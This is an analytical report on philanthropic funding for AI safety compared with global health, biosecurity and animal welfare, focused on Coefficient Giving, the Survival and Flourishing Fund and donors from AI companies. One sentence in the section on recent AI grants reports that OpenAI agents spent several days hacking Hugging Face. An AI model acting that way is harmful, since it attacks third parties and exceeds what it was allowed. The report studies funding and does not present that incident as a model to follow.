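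Some of the disagreement may not reflect what the recommenders believe. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. When the author objected, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. Another recommender, who thought they might be the colleague described, endorsed the post but said the original curves made more sense in context. The author also complained about faulty software and having to look through up to 200 applications. SFF replied that it asked recommenders to skim them all but form opinions on only 50. The author still thought the grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

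The same post credits SFF with keeping its grants responsive to its funders' views. It also reports that SFF had tried to limit the share of its money going to "advocacy" projects. As at Good Ventures, limits on what the panel could consider were set separately from the method for combining its members' opinions.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) directly widened the range of causes it funds by planning separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each was to have its own recommenders and $2 million to $4 million, and together they make up 30% of the $20 million to $40 million SFF expected to distribute that year. SFF said it was highly confident that animals are sentient, and that it wanted to reach work it might not have supported before. It was particularly interested in projects connecting animals or the climate with AI, so some of this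 money may still go to AI. But a separate round guarantees animal welfare some money however the main panel votes, much as a bucket does.

### Donors from AI companies

A much larger change may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. By comparison, Coefficient has directed just over $8 billion since 2014. If the co-founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $560 million a year, more than Coefficient gave it in 2025.

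Anthropic also has about 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires, and it matches their gifts of equity with company shares. It has promised another 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the offering price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the shares could lose value before then.

More donors could mean a wider range of values. If one donor won't defend a project, its leaders can ask another, and thousands of employees are unlikely to share all of Moskovitz's reservations. Berger expects Coefficient to grow but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Some of the new donors have little connection to AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie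 to Claude*.

Many of the donors at Anthropic come from the same circles as the existing funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Karnofsky, who wrote the original case for worldview diversification, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. If these donors also share the existing funders' assumptions about value, adding more of them won't hedge against a mistake in those assumptions.

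Their jobs may narrow the range further. Some people in effective altruism expect donors from the AI industry to avoid funding its critics. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, considers it unlikely that much of the money will reach MIRI or PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient could have had other reasons. But a donor whose fortune depends on an AI company has a financial reason to prefer safety work that leaves the company free to grow, whatever her views about future people.

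Some donors have tried to remove that kind of incentive. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said it would normally donate any equity from its impact investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Anthropic's own fund, by contrast, is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic keeps control of the decisions and, unlike a foundation, does not have to file public tax returns for it. According to the New Indian Express, Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its equity for lobbying or political giving.

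Advisers could have as much influence as the donors. Coefficient is expanding its advice to major philanthropists, and Longview offers similar services. A newly rich engineer with little free time may let these advisers choose her grants. If most of her colleagues do the same, a few grantmakers will again decide what gets funded, though they will no longer need one couple's approval.

Cameron Meyer Shorb runs the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research in one of the fields that Good Ventures left. He told KSL that he expects quite a bit of new support for animal advocacy and an outsized role for midsize donors. He has spoken with a couple of Anthropic employees, but thinks his relationships with the advisers who help donors plan their giving may matter more.

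## Grant records: money for AI safety compared with other causes

The grant record so far mostly reflects one couple's fortune, though donors from AI companies may eventually spread their money more widely. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Tuna and Moskovitz supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given away by September 2026. If worldview diversification guided that money, other causes should have kept substantial budgets even as the organisation grew more worried about AI.

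Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has greatly increased its funding for global health. It directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024 and has committed $1 billion for 2026. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grew almost as much, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and by September it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Its biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and then to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

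### Ten years of totals

The main record for earlier years is a database of individual grants, which outsiders have added up in different ways. The table combines their totals with the amounts the organisation announced, in millions of dollars. A dash marks a year without a comparable total.

| Period | AI safety | Biosecurity | GiveWell's recommendations | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021, average rise per year | 3.1, plus 8.8 labelled "longtermism" | 3.9 | 3.9 | 57.5 |
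| 2017 | – | – | 75 | – |
| 2020 | – | – | 100 | – |
| 2021 | Under 30 | – | 300 planned | – |
| 2022 | At least 15, part of year | 14, part of year | 500 tentatively planned | – |
| 2023 | – | – | 100 | – |
| 2024 | 168 | 30 | 87 | About 670 |
| 2025 | 351 | 65 | About 100 | Over 1,000 |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 expected | Over 150 by September | 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The top row comes from *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted*, which fits a straight line to Open Philanthropy's yearly grants under each label. The part-year figures for 2022 are grants in the public database. The AI and biosecurity figures from 2024 onwards are commitments, as are most of the GiveWell figures. The GiveWell figures for 2023 and 2025 are each a third of a three-year commitment. The 2024 total is inferred from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), in which Berger reported that giving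 had grown by over 50% to more than $1 billion.

Grants labelled AI, biosecurity or longtermism together account for a little over a quarter of the yearly increase up to 2021, so AI did not dominate the early growth. AI funding then overtook global health funding. AI received about twice as much as GiveWell's recommendations in 2024 and about three and a half times as much in 2025. A single decision in July 2026 to increase funding for GiveWell closed that gap.

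### What counts as an AI grant

Coefficient's AI total for 2025 depends on what it includes. Berger's letter gives $157 million for technical AI safety alone, and adding security and fieldbuilding brings the total to $351 million. Manifund arrived at about $400 million by adding up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for other opportunities to reduce global catastrophic risks. The $351 million may leave out some AI governance and policy work, which Coefficient's own categories don't mention, while Manifund may have counted a few grants that have little to do with AI. Berger's figure for 2024 technical AI safety commitments also changed slightly, from roughly $50 million in March 2025 to $46 million a year later.

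The labels in the old database caused bigger errors. *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public grant records, sorted Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into a few broad causes. Some grants had two labels, "longtermism" and AI, but the downloadable file kept only one of them. A reader who looked at the raw data for that year found only $1.8 million for AI, in one grant, and concluded that FTX was giving ten times as much. The file listed a March 2022 grant of over $13 million only under longtermism. Counting it as AI funding makes the AI total at least eight times larger.

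Leaving out a cause can also change every other cause's share. The 2022 tally excluded about 20% of Open Philanthropy's grants, including those for criminal justice reform, because they didn't fit the author's main categories. If a cause gets 40% of all the money, excluding a fifth of the total from other causes raises its share to 50%. That difference is enough to determine whether Open Philanthropy met its 2018 forecast for longtermist causes.

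Some grants come from one cause's budget but help another. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) describes a fund for effective giving and careers that has made over $30 million in grants since 2022. Some of this money goes to groups that raise donations for global health charities, but a tally by fund would not count it as health spending.

### Commitments and payments

A funder can commit to a grant years before the recipient gets the money. According to Coefficient Giving, the company that employs most of its staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It recommends them to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks and decides whether to pay.

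Large grants often cover several years. The 2026 commitments to Redwood Research and Epoch AI total about $138 million, but Redwood's covers two years and Epoch's covers three. Spread evenly, they would provide about $58 million a year. Annual totals therefore overstate funding in a year with many long grants, and may show a drop the next year even if every grantee keeps spending at the same rate.

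Coefficient's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell may not all fund grants in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and over $400 million for the first half of 2026. GiveWell expects the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion, including money from its other donors, who gave it $307 million in 2024. If they give a similar amount in 2026 and grants total $1 billion, only about $700 million of Coefficient's commitment will fund grants that year.

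The difference between commitments and payments may also explain why the overall totals disagree. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, but its headline commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and GiveWell already total $2.15 billion, before counting farm animals, science or economic growth. Berger told Smith that by late August Coefficient had spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, which would also exceed $2 billion. Neither figure is precise enough to calculate each cause's exact share.

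The dates in different records don't match either. GiveWell's reporting year starts in February, so its 2021 figures include January 2022, when Open Philanthropy recorded $26 million in global health grants. The 2022 tally suggests that Open Philanthropy also recorded some of its 2021 commitments months later. This may be one reason the straight line for GiveWell's recommendations fits so badly, scoring 0.04, where 1 is a perfect fit.

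### Whether Coefficient still publishes its grants

Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that each fund has its own database with "the vast majority" of the grants it has ever made, and that new entries usually appear within a few months. Some people in effective altruism believe that Coefficient now publishes only selected grants, which overstates the change. However, the separate databases replace a single list, and Coefficient stopped writing a summary page for most grants in mid-2025. In its privacy policy, Coefficient says only that it publishes "many grants".

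The old grants database was also incomplete. Open Philanthropy said in *Our process for publishing grant pages* that it would publish "almost all" grants, with exceptions for safety, privacy and impact. The database also generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors accounted for about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Berger warned in March 2025 that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work, and said he might discontinue it.

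The gaps probably don't affect all causes equally. Open Philanthropy said it might keep some grants private, such as those on contentious political issues, because opponents could use the information. That exception is more likely to cover a grant to influence AI legislation than a grant for bednets, so public records may understate AI policy spending. But a database that leaves out gifts from outside donors makes AI's share look larger. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million in two years on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, mostly to global health.

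Reporting delays have already misled at least one careful analyst. *Historical EA funding data*, a November 2025 update to the 2022 tally of the same name, originally said that funders were squeezing global health to pay for AI. It estimated some 2025 totals by doubling the figures for the first half of the year. Readers pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its spending on catastrophic risks that year, and that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than the estimate. A revision added the missing money and withdrew the conclusion that overall funding was falling, along with some other observations. GiveWell's total for the year was more than twice the original estimate of roughly $195 million.

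The *EA Grants Database*, a site that one person built in early 2026, collects these records in one place. When it launched, a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient grants after September, although the fund pages listed some. The author soon fixed this.

By mid-2026 Manifund could find 226 published AI grants for 2025. Coefficient's technical safety team alone made more than 200 that year, which would leave at most about 25 for governance, fieldbuilding and everything else in the two funds, so the published list probably omits some grants or combines several into one entry, as Coefficient's policy allows. But the published grants added up to more than Coefficient's official AI total, so the list apparently covered most of the money by then. Outsiders probably can't check the 2026 figures in the same way until well into 2027.

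The missing summaries may matter more than the missing entries for anyone who wants to know why a grant was made. A database row gives the recipient and the amount, while the old pages also briefly described the work and sometimes named the programme that funded it.

### Farm animals

Recent data are weakest for farm animal welfare. Coefficient said in September 2026 that it was significantly increasing its giving to the cause, but announced no amount. From 2015 to 2021, Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals rose by an average of $8.1 million a year, faster than any other category except longtermism. This growth is consistent with its 2018 statement that it did not plan to shrink this work.

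The 2022 tally estimated that effective animal charities would get about 5% of the money from the funders it covered that year, the smallest share since 2015. A reader replied that Open Philanthropy had made several large grants in 2021 that would last two or three years, so the charities might not have had less to spend. Across the funders in the updated tally, inflation-adjusted funding fell between 2022 and 2024 by 23% for animal welfare, 13% for longtermist causes and 9% for global health. These totals combine several funders, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy cut its animal budget.

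A funder with equal confidence in both worldviews could still give much more to AI than to animal welfare, because the animal field can't yet absorb as much money. *The $120 million question* estimates that the field's four largest funds, including Coefficient's, could use about $120 million of new money within a year, about an eighth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. So a small share doesn't necessarily mean that a funder thinks animals matter little.

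Survey respondents would still prefer a different split. A commenter on *EA is underfunding animal advocacy* pointed out that, by the post's method, AI risk also gets a smaller share than people in effective altruism want, while global health gets a larger one. Another commenter attributed the mismatch to the surveys reaching people who don't control the money.

### The 2018 forecasts

In 2018, Open Philanthropy forecast that at least 50% of its available capital would go to long-termist causes and about 10% to straightforward charity (GiveWell's recommendations). The forecasts covered many years of giving, but rough yearly shares still show which way the money has moved.

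AI safety and biosecurity together received $416 million in 2025, and GiveWell's recommendations received about $100 million. If total giving was $1 billion, that leaves about $484 million for everything else, including science, farm animals and housing policy. The table assumes that this remainder stays the same in 2026. For AI and biosecurity, it counts only the commitments that Coefficient has reported or expects.

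| Share of giving | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 without the July increase | 2026 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and biosecurity | 30% | 42% | 64% | 44% |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 13% | 10% | 10% | 38% |
| Everything else | 57% | 48% | 27% | 18% |

The July increase for GiveWell cut the combined share for AI and biosecurity by about 20 percentage points without reducing funding for either. AI's share is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone has become more doubtful of the case for AI safety. Coefficient is also expanding its other programmes. If spending on those doubled, AI and biosecurity would together get 37% of the total and GiveWell 32%.

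On these figures, long-termist causes received less than 50% of the money in 2024 and 2025. But the 2018 forecast was about capital from Good Ventures, and more than $200 million of the 2025 money came from other donors. If none of the other donors' money went to AI or biosecurity, those two causes received about 52% of the Good Ventures money. Some long-termist work, such as AI policy, may also be missing from Coefficient's totals. The forecast could be right or wrong for 2025, depending on which donors and grants one counts.

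The records are clearer about GiveWell. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving expected the grant to be a little over 10% of that year's giving, close to the 2018 forecast, and mentioned the old idea of straightforward charity. Over the longer run, GiveWell's recommendations have received much more than 10%. By December 2025, Coefficient had committed more than $1 billion to them. If it had given away $7 billion by September 2026, over $2 billion of it that year, its total to the end of 2025 was below $5 billion, and GiveWell's share was more than a fifth.

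The other forecasts are harder to check. Open Philanthropy had expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy and scientific research, but its March 2025 update gives only a combined figure of more than $900 million for science, policy, global development and farm animals under one manager. That total doesn't show whether each programme reached its minimum.

Outside donors will make such comparisons even harder. For example, Open Philanthropy's fund against lead poisoning raised $104 million from Good Ventures and several other funders to spend over four years. If other donors provided $80 million of such a fund, Good Ventures could keep its own health budget unchanged, or move up to $80 million from health to AI without reducing total health spending. Berger acknowledged in 2025 that Open Philanthropy did not yet have clear principles for handling this.

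A funder that accepted Greaves and MacAskill's 4,000-fold advantage for AI safety and simply maximised expected value would have given almost nothing to global health. Coefficient gave it hundreds of millions of dollars and then committed a billion more, so even with these uncertainties, the totals show that it did not allocate its money that way.

A budget can stay divided between causes for reasons unrelated to moral doubt. In March 2025 Berger said that Open Philanthropy had increased its technical AI safety spending too slowly. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants, and he thought it had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making the research more useful. If he was right, AI's share was low in 2024 partly because the AI team couldn't find and assess enough good grants. In September 2026 Coefficient still described staff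 time as the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work.

### Why the budgets grew in 2026

Coefficient Giving gave more to GiveWell mainly because it expected much larger donations to global health in the next few years, from Good Ventures and others. It described the $1 billion as a one-off surge. If later donors will fund the best opportunities, a donor with cash today should spend it before they arrive, while lives are still cheaper to save. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new countries before they can use larger sums well.

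Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would mean about $37 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation gives. Berger said he had basically no idea how much of the money Coefficient would handle.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks its forecast of funding for global health and wellbeing into three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of them that will go to charity soon, and the share of those donations that will go to the field. Errors compound when these are multiplied, so if each number were half of what Coefficient expects, the field would receive only an eighth of the expected money. Coefficient considers it equally likely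 that the total will be much larger than expected, and would rather change course later than wait.

The September announcement on AI safety also cited expected donations, along with shorter timelines. Either reason can justify a larger budget under almost any set of values, because a funder who expects wealthy new donors has a reason to prepare every field for them. Good Ventures' own available assets also rose by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, and it has long wanted to spend faster. Coefficient said in July that it was deferring more to that wish because it expected more money in the future.

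In March Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because he would rather build organisations that could grow later than raise the total at once. Six months later Coefficient expected to almost triple its AI giving. Given this change, the budget seems to depend more on available grants, staff and expected money than on a fixed share for each worldview.

### Equal bars within global health

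Coefficient said it sent so much of the health money to GiveWell partly because it wants the last dollar it spends on health to do as much good as the last dollar GiveWell spends. Otherwise, moving money from one to the other would help more people at no extra cost.

The two organisations use different units. GiveWell compares grants with giving cash to poor people. Coefficient compares them with giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, so each dollar of a 1,000x grant does as much good as giving such a person $1,000. In July Coefficient lowered its bar for funding from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, which it converts to 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's bar was then 6x, or about 1,330x in Coefficient's units. GiveWell was therefore turning down grants at 5x that would have passed Coefficient's new bar, and it could fund them if it had more money.

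The conversion rate depends partly on how sceptical a funder should be. In 2025 GiveWell and Coefficient assessed samples of each other's grants. Coefficient rated GiveWell's grants 11% higher on average than GiveWell did, but it rated its own grants, many of them risky bets on policy or research, about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient gave equal weight to both organisations' researchers, which raised its adjustment for this difference from 1.18 to 1.6.

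Coefficient also puts 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does. It had assumed that half of the benefits of GiveWell's grants came through health, but now put the figure at 77%. The combined effect on how good GiveWell's recommendations look to Coefficient is

(1.6 / 1.18) × (0.77 × 1.25 + 0.23) / (0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5) ≈ 1.44

Coefficient cited this 44% improvement as one of the reasons for its December commitment of $175 million. This is a rare documented case in which a funder hedged between two ways of judging evidence and the result helped change a budget. The equal weighting protected Coefficient against being too optimistic about its own grants. Coefficient also said it wanted to be slightly more generous to GiveWell than its calculations implied, because it was probably biased towards its own work.

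Coefficient's 1,000x bar covers only global health and wellbeing. It has not published a bar for AI in the same units, so outsiders cannot tell whether its last AI grant of 2026 did more good by its standards than its last health grant. Berger's letter says Coefficient has tried to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes and "sometimes across cause areas", but still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews.

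Worldview diversification played a smaller part in the stated reasons. In December Berger thought that GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants added "a modicum of worldview diversification" to Coefficient's riskier ones, and in July he still thought this was modestly valuable. Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, disagreed both times because he thought the comparison of funding bars already captured the benefits. Both men supported the same $1 billion, so the grant record would look the same whichever of them was right.

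## Grant records within AI safety, and tests of cause and effect

Two grantmakers can approve the same AI grant for different reasons, just as Berger and Reid both supported the $1 billion for GiveWell. Sorting AI grants by purpose helps show which ones depend on particular values, and whether anyone has used an AI budget to hedge between values.

### What recent AI grants pay for

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution wants to combine theory with experiments to become more confident that superintelligent AI will be safe, or to find out why that is so hard. Redwood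 Research's grant of more than $70 million pays for its research on keeping AI systems under control. Epoch AI's $68 million will let it expand its tests of AI abilities and study the economics of AI.

At GiveWell's $4,500 per life, $160 million would save about 36,000 people. A donor who counts only the eight billion people now alive should prefer giving that money to Resolution if the grant lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 225,000. If she counts 100 trillion future people, a reduction of one in 2.8 billion is enough. For the $70 million to Redwood, the thresholds are about one in 510,000 and one in 6.4 billion. Nobody has measured what these grants achieve, but a donor who thinks they meet the threshold based on people now alive can support them without accepting longtermism.

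The table adds examples from Manifund's bulletin, Open Philanthropy's old grant list *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, and the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*.

| Purpose | Example | Values that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | Resolution, $160 million | Concern for people alive today, if the danger is near; longtermism justifies paying more |
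| Control | Redwood Research, over $70 million | Almost any |
| Evaluation and forecasting | Epoch AI, $68 million | Almost any |
| Policy | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), $3 million | Depends on which harms the policies target |
| Fieldbuilding | BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, $25.6 million | Almost any, but the benefits come later |
| Digital minds | Macroscopic, a Swiss funder of work on AI welfare | Moral concern for AI systems; longtermism isn't necessary |
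| Present harms | 14 European groups, €1.8 million | Concern for people alive today |

Control research can appeal even to donors who insist on evidence, because researchers can check whether a safeguard stops an existing system. Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Resolution's aim of greater confidence probably matters more to longtermists. By Bostrom's figures, someone who counts only people alive today would often accept a substantial risk to get the benefits of advanced AI sooner.

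Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, sort Open Philanthropy's AI work into three kinds: finding out what AI systems can do, building safeguards, and training people and strengthening institutions. All of it focuses on the worst risks. They are usually sceptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce those risks, and they often find proposed rules against smaller harms too restrictive. A funder who divided her AI budget between worldviews might spend some of it on reducing those smaller harms, so Open Philanthropy's mix looks more like the choice of a funder with a single worldview.

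Coefficient's public grant records badly understate how much of its AI safety funding goes to technical research. As of November 2026, Manifund could not find the Resolution or Redwood grants in Coefficient's database, or $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together these come to about $240 million, as much as all 75 grants that Coefficient's main AI fund listed for the year.

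The 2024 records have a similar problem. *All Source Checks* (Longterm Wiki, 2026) cites an analysis in which 68% of $28 million in recorded technical grants went to evaluations and benchmarks. But *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) gives about $25 million for benchmarks out of roughly $50 million, or about half.

### AI grants that rest on other values

Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams hedge across possible timelines, which addresses uncertainty about facts, not values. Open Philanthropy's policy of funding people who disagreed about AI was also mainly a hedge against factual uncertainty. Berger and Oehlsen mention that it funded one group that found language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and another that found current models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Coefficient still runs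 its AI safety work under global catastrophic risks, and has not publicly assigned any of it to its global health, science or animal-inclusive worldviews.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to assigning AI grants to different values. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that the fund created the Freedom and Fairness tracks because political camps tend to champion one value or the other, so a panel seeking consensus might neglect both. For each track, SFF wanted reviewers who "specifically espouse that value". SFF considers serving freedom and fairness a moral imperative, but also a step towards reducing risks to humanity, so a longtermist could support both tracks.

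The tracks didn't always lead to different grantees. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest Fairness Track recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, which Open Philanthropy was already funding through its catastrophic risk work.

Some funders outside this circle pay for AI safety for other reasons. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $150,000 in 2026 for international meetings of scientists on AI risk, under a programme for democracy, rights and governance. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research. The institute argues that people need confidence in powerful AI systems to benefit from them. These examples show that AI safety can attract money without longtermism, though the funders aren't hedging against it.

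### Forecasts written in advance

A funder could measure the effect of a hedge by writing down, before adopting it, how she would otherwise spend her money. Open Philanthropy published its 2018 forecasts more than a year after it announced worldview diversification, and did not say what it would have spent without the policy. The forecasts also didn't cover the mix of AI grants. Berger says that grantmakers record predictions about the grants they approve, but those predictions concern the grants' results, not what the same people would have funded with different values.

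The Survival and Flourishing Fund's budget estimates for its 2026 main round allow a more limited test. The table compares them with the recommendations that Manifund reports.

| Recommenders | Estimate | Recommended | Expected share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20 million | $13.49 million | 71% | 21% |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $31.22 million | 14% | 49% |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $8.02 million | 14% | 13% |
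| Simulated average | None | $10.40 million | None | 16% |

The Freedom Track directed almost eight times the upper end of its estimate. Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a funder and supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million, which explains much of the increase in the total but not why the Freedom Track's share more than tripled. The funders may have trusted its recommenders more, or it may have had better applications. The advance estimates did not limit what each track could direct, so they did not work like separate budgets for different values.

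### Grants before and after a contest

The essays that won Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest mostly argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than the judges thought. If they had persuaded the organisation, it might have spent less on AI safety or more on measuring the danger. Total spending rose, but about half of the technical funding in 2024 went to benchmarks.

That pattern could mean the contest made Open Philanthropy less sure of its estimates, but it could equally be a response to better AI systems. Berger explains that governments and AI companies were using some of the benchmarks to measure whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics, and he doesn't mention the contest. Berger and Oehlsen do say that the Forecasting Research Institute's prize-winning paper "strongly challenged our thinking at the time", but they name no grant that changed as a result.

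A better test would compare grants that an essay bears on with grants that it doesn't. Wheaton's winning essay argued that AI systems were unlikely to deceive their trainers, which should weaken the case for research on deception but not for research on how terrorists might misuse AI. Suppose a funder spends $20 million on each before the contest, then $30 million on deception and $60 million on misuse two years later. Both budgets grew, but deception research gets $30 million less than if it had grown as fast as misuse research. That gap would be some evidence that the essay mattered, especially if the funder had planned equal growth.

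Outsiders would struggle to run this test on Coefficient's recent grants. Since mid-2025, Coefficient has not written summary pages for most of them, and a general support grant may pay for both kinds of research.

### Funders that did not divide by worldview

The FTX Future Fund was a longtermist funder with no separate budget for global health or farm animals. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, it said it planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. By mid-2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Only $20 million, or 15%, went to AI, while $30 million went to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes and $34 million to effective altruism.

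So a funder can drop the other worldviews without spending most of its money on AI. Of the $73 million in grants and investments that the Future Fund's staff found themselves, only $5 million went to AI, all of it to one project. Outside regrantors, who were given their own budgets by the fund, put $11 million of their $31 million into AI. The projects each group knew about may have mattered as much as its values. Some of the effective altruism money may also have helped people enter AI safety. All of these grants came before ChatGPT's public release.

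More recent figures from Manifund allow a comparison of growth:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 2.4 times |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 3.3 times |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | 2.7 times |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 1.8 times |

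Coefficient's AI budget grew at a rate in the middle of the four funders'. If worldview diversification had held back that growth, the budget should have grown more slowly than the others. All four funders were probably responding to the same advances in AI and the same expected donations. But the comparison can't rule out an effect on the budget's size, because if diversification had halved Coefficient's AI budget in both years, the growth rate would be the same.

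The comparison is also getting harder, because Moskovitz now supplies nearly half the money for SFF's Main Round. Longview's figure for 2026 is a target, and SFF's Main Round total includes some grants outside AI.

A funder that does not divide its budget also seems to make a similar mix of grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes a fund that selects projects for their effect on global catastrophic risks. Its 2025 grants supported AI governance in America and Europe, training for government careers, and discussions of AI and arms control. Coefficient funds much the same kinds of work, which is weak evidence that dividing its wider budget did not change its choices within AI.

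### Records of decisions

Berger's review of 2024 is the closest thing to a public memo on the size of the AI budget. The previous manager of technical grants had moved to other work, and a search for a senior outside replacement had failed. Nobody was clearly responsible for AI information security, which aims to stop people stealing AI models. Berger called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risk, and said a major consideration was whether his staff could find projects able to use the money well. He did not describe a worldview's share of the funds as a limit on this spending.

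A year earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) attributed the organization's expansion of catastrophic risk work to a "chaotic macro environment". Neither explanation relies on a change in moral beliefs.

Funders now approve individual AI grants too quickly to debate longtermism each time. Resolution says its grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The grant to the mathematicians' institute took 12 days. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Any hedging over values would therefore have to happen earlier, when someone sets the AI team's budget or funding bar.

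A useful memo would record that budget, along with the weakest grant the team approved and the best one it rejected. It would also record whether more money, more staff time or a different donor would have reversed the rejection. Coefficient published the arithmetic behind its adjustment to GiveWell's estimates, so such records are possible.

### Causes that change together

An increase in AI funding often follows several changes at once, including growth in donors' assets. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz had given away more than $4 billion, and that Moskovitz had another $11 billion in his personal fortune and their foundation had about $10 billion. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on AI. If so, progress in AI makes the danger look more urgent and gives them more to spend.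 Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of donations to AI companies' stock market listings.

A crash could help separate the two causes. Chen considers an 80% fall in AI companies' value or revenue within two years. If share prices fell that far while AI systems stayed just as capable, and funders kept their AI budgets the same, concern about AI would explain those budgets better than wealth would. But a crash might mean that AI was progressing more slowly, and one of Chen's commenters thought safety funding would then be worth much less.

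Donor preference can change the mix of grants even if estimates of the risk stay the same. For example, Good Ventures refused to fund work on digital minds until October 2025.

Staff capacity is more complicated, because worldview diversification may have influenced it. A funder that decided in 2016 to work only on catastrophic risks might have hired AI specialists instead of health researchers. By 2025 it would have had more people to assess AI grants, and probably more groups to fund. Diversification could then have reduced AI spending through hiring, even if the AI team never ran out of money. But, like Open Philanthropy, this funder might still have failed to find a senior technical grantmaker.

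### A counterfactual budget for 2025

Suppose a funder had the same assets as Good Ventures and its founders in 2025, but held only a longtermist worldview. Good Ventures provided roughly $800 million of Coefficient's giving that year. In the table, this money is assumed to cover all $351 million of the AI safety commitments and all $65 million for biosecurity.

| Assumption | AI safety spending |
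|---|---|
| She gives AI 15% of $800 million, as the Future Fund did | $120 million |
| She can't find or assess more good AI grants than Coefficient did | $351 million |
| She gives all $800 million to AI and biosecurity, in Coefficient's proportions | $675 million |
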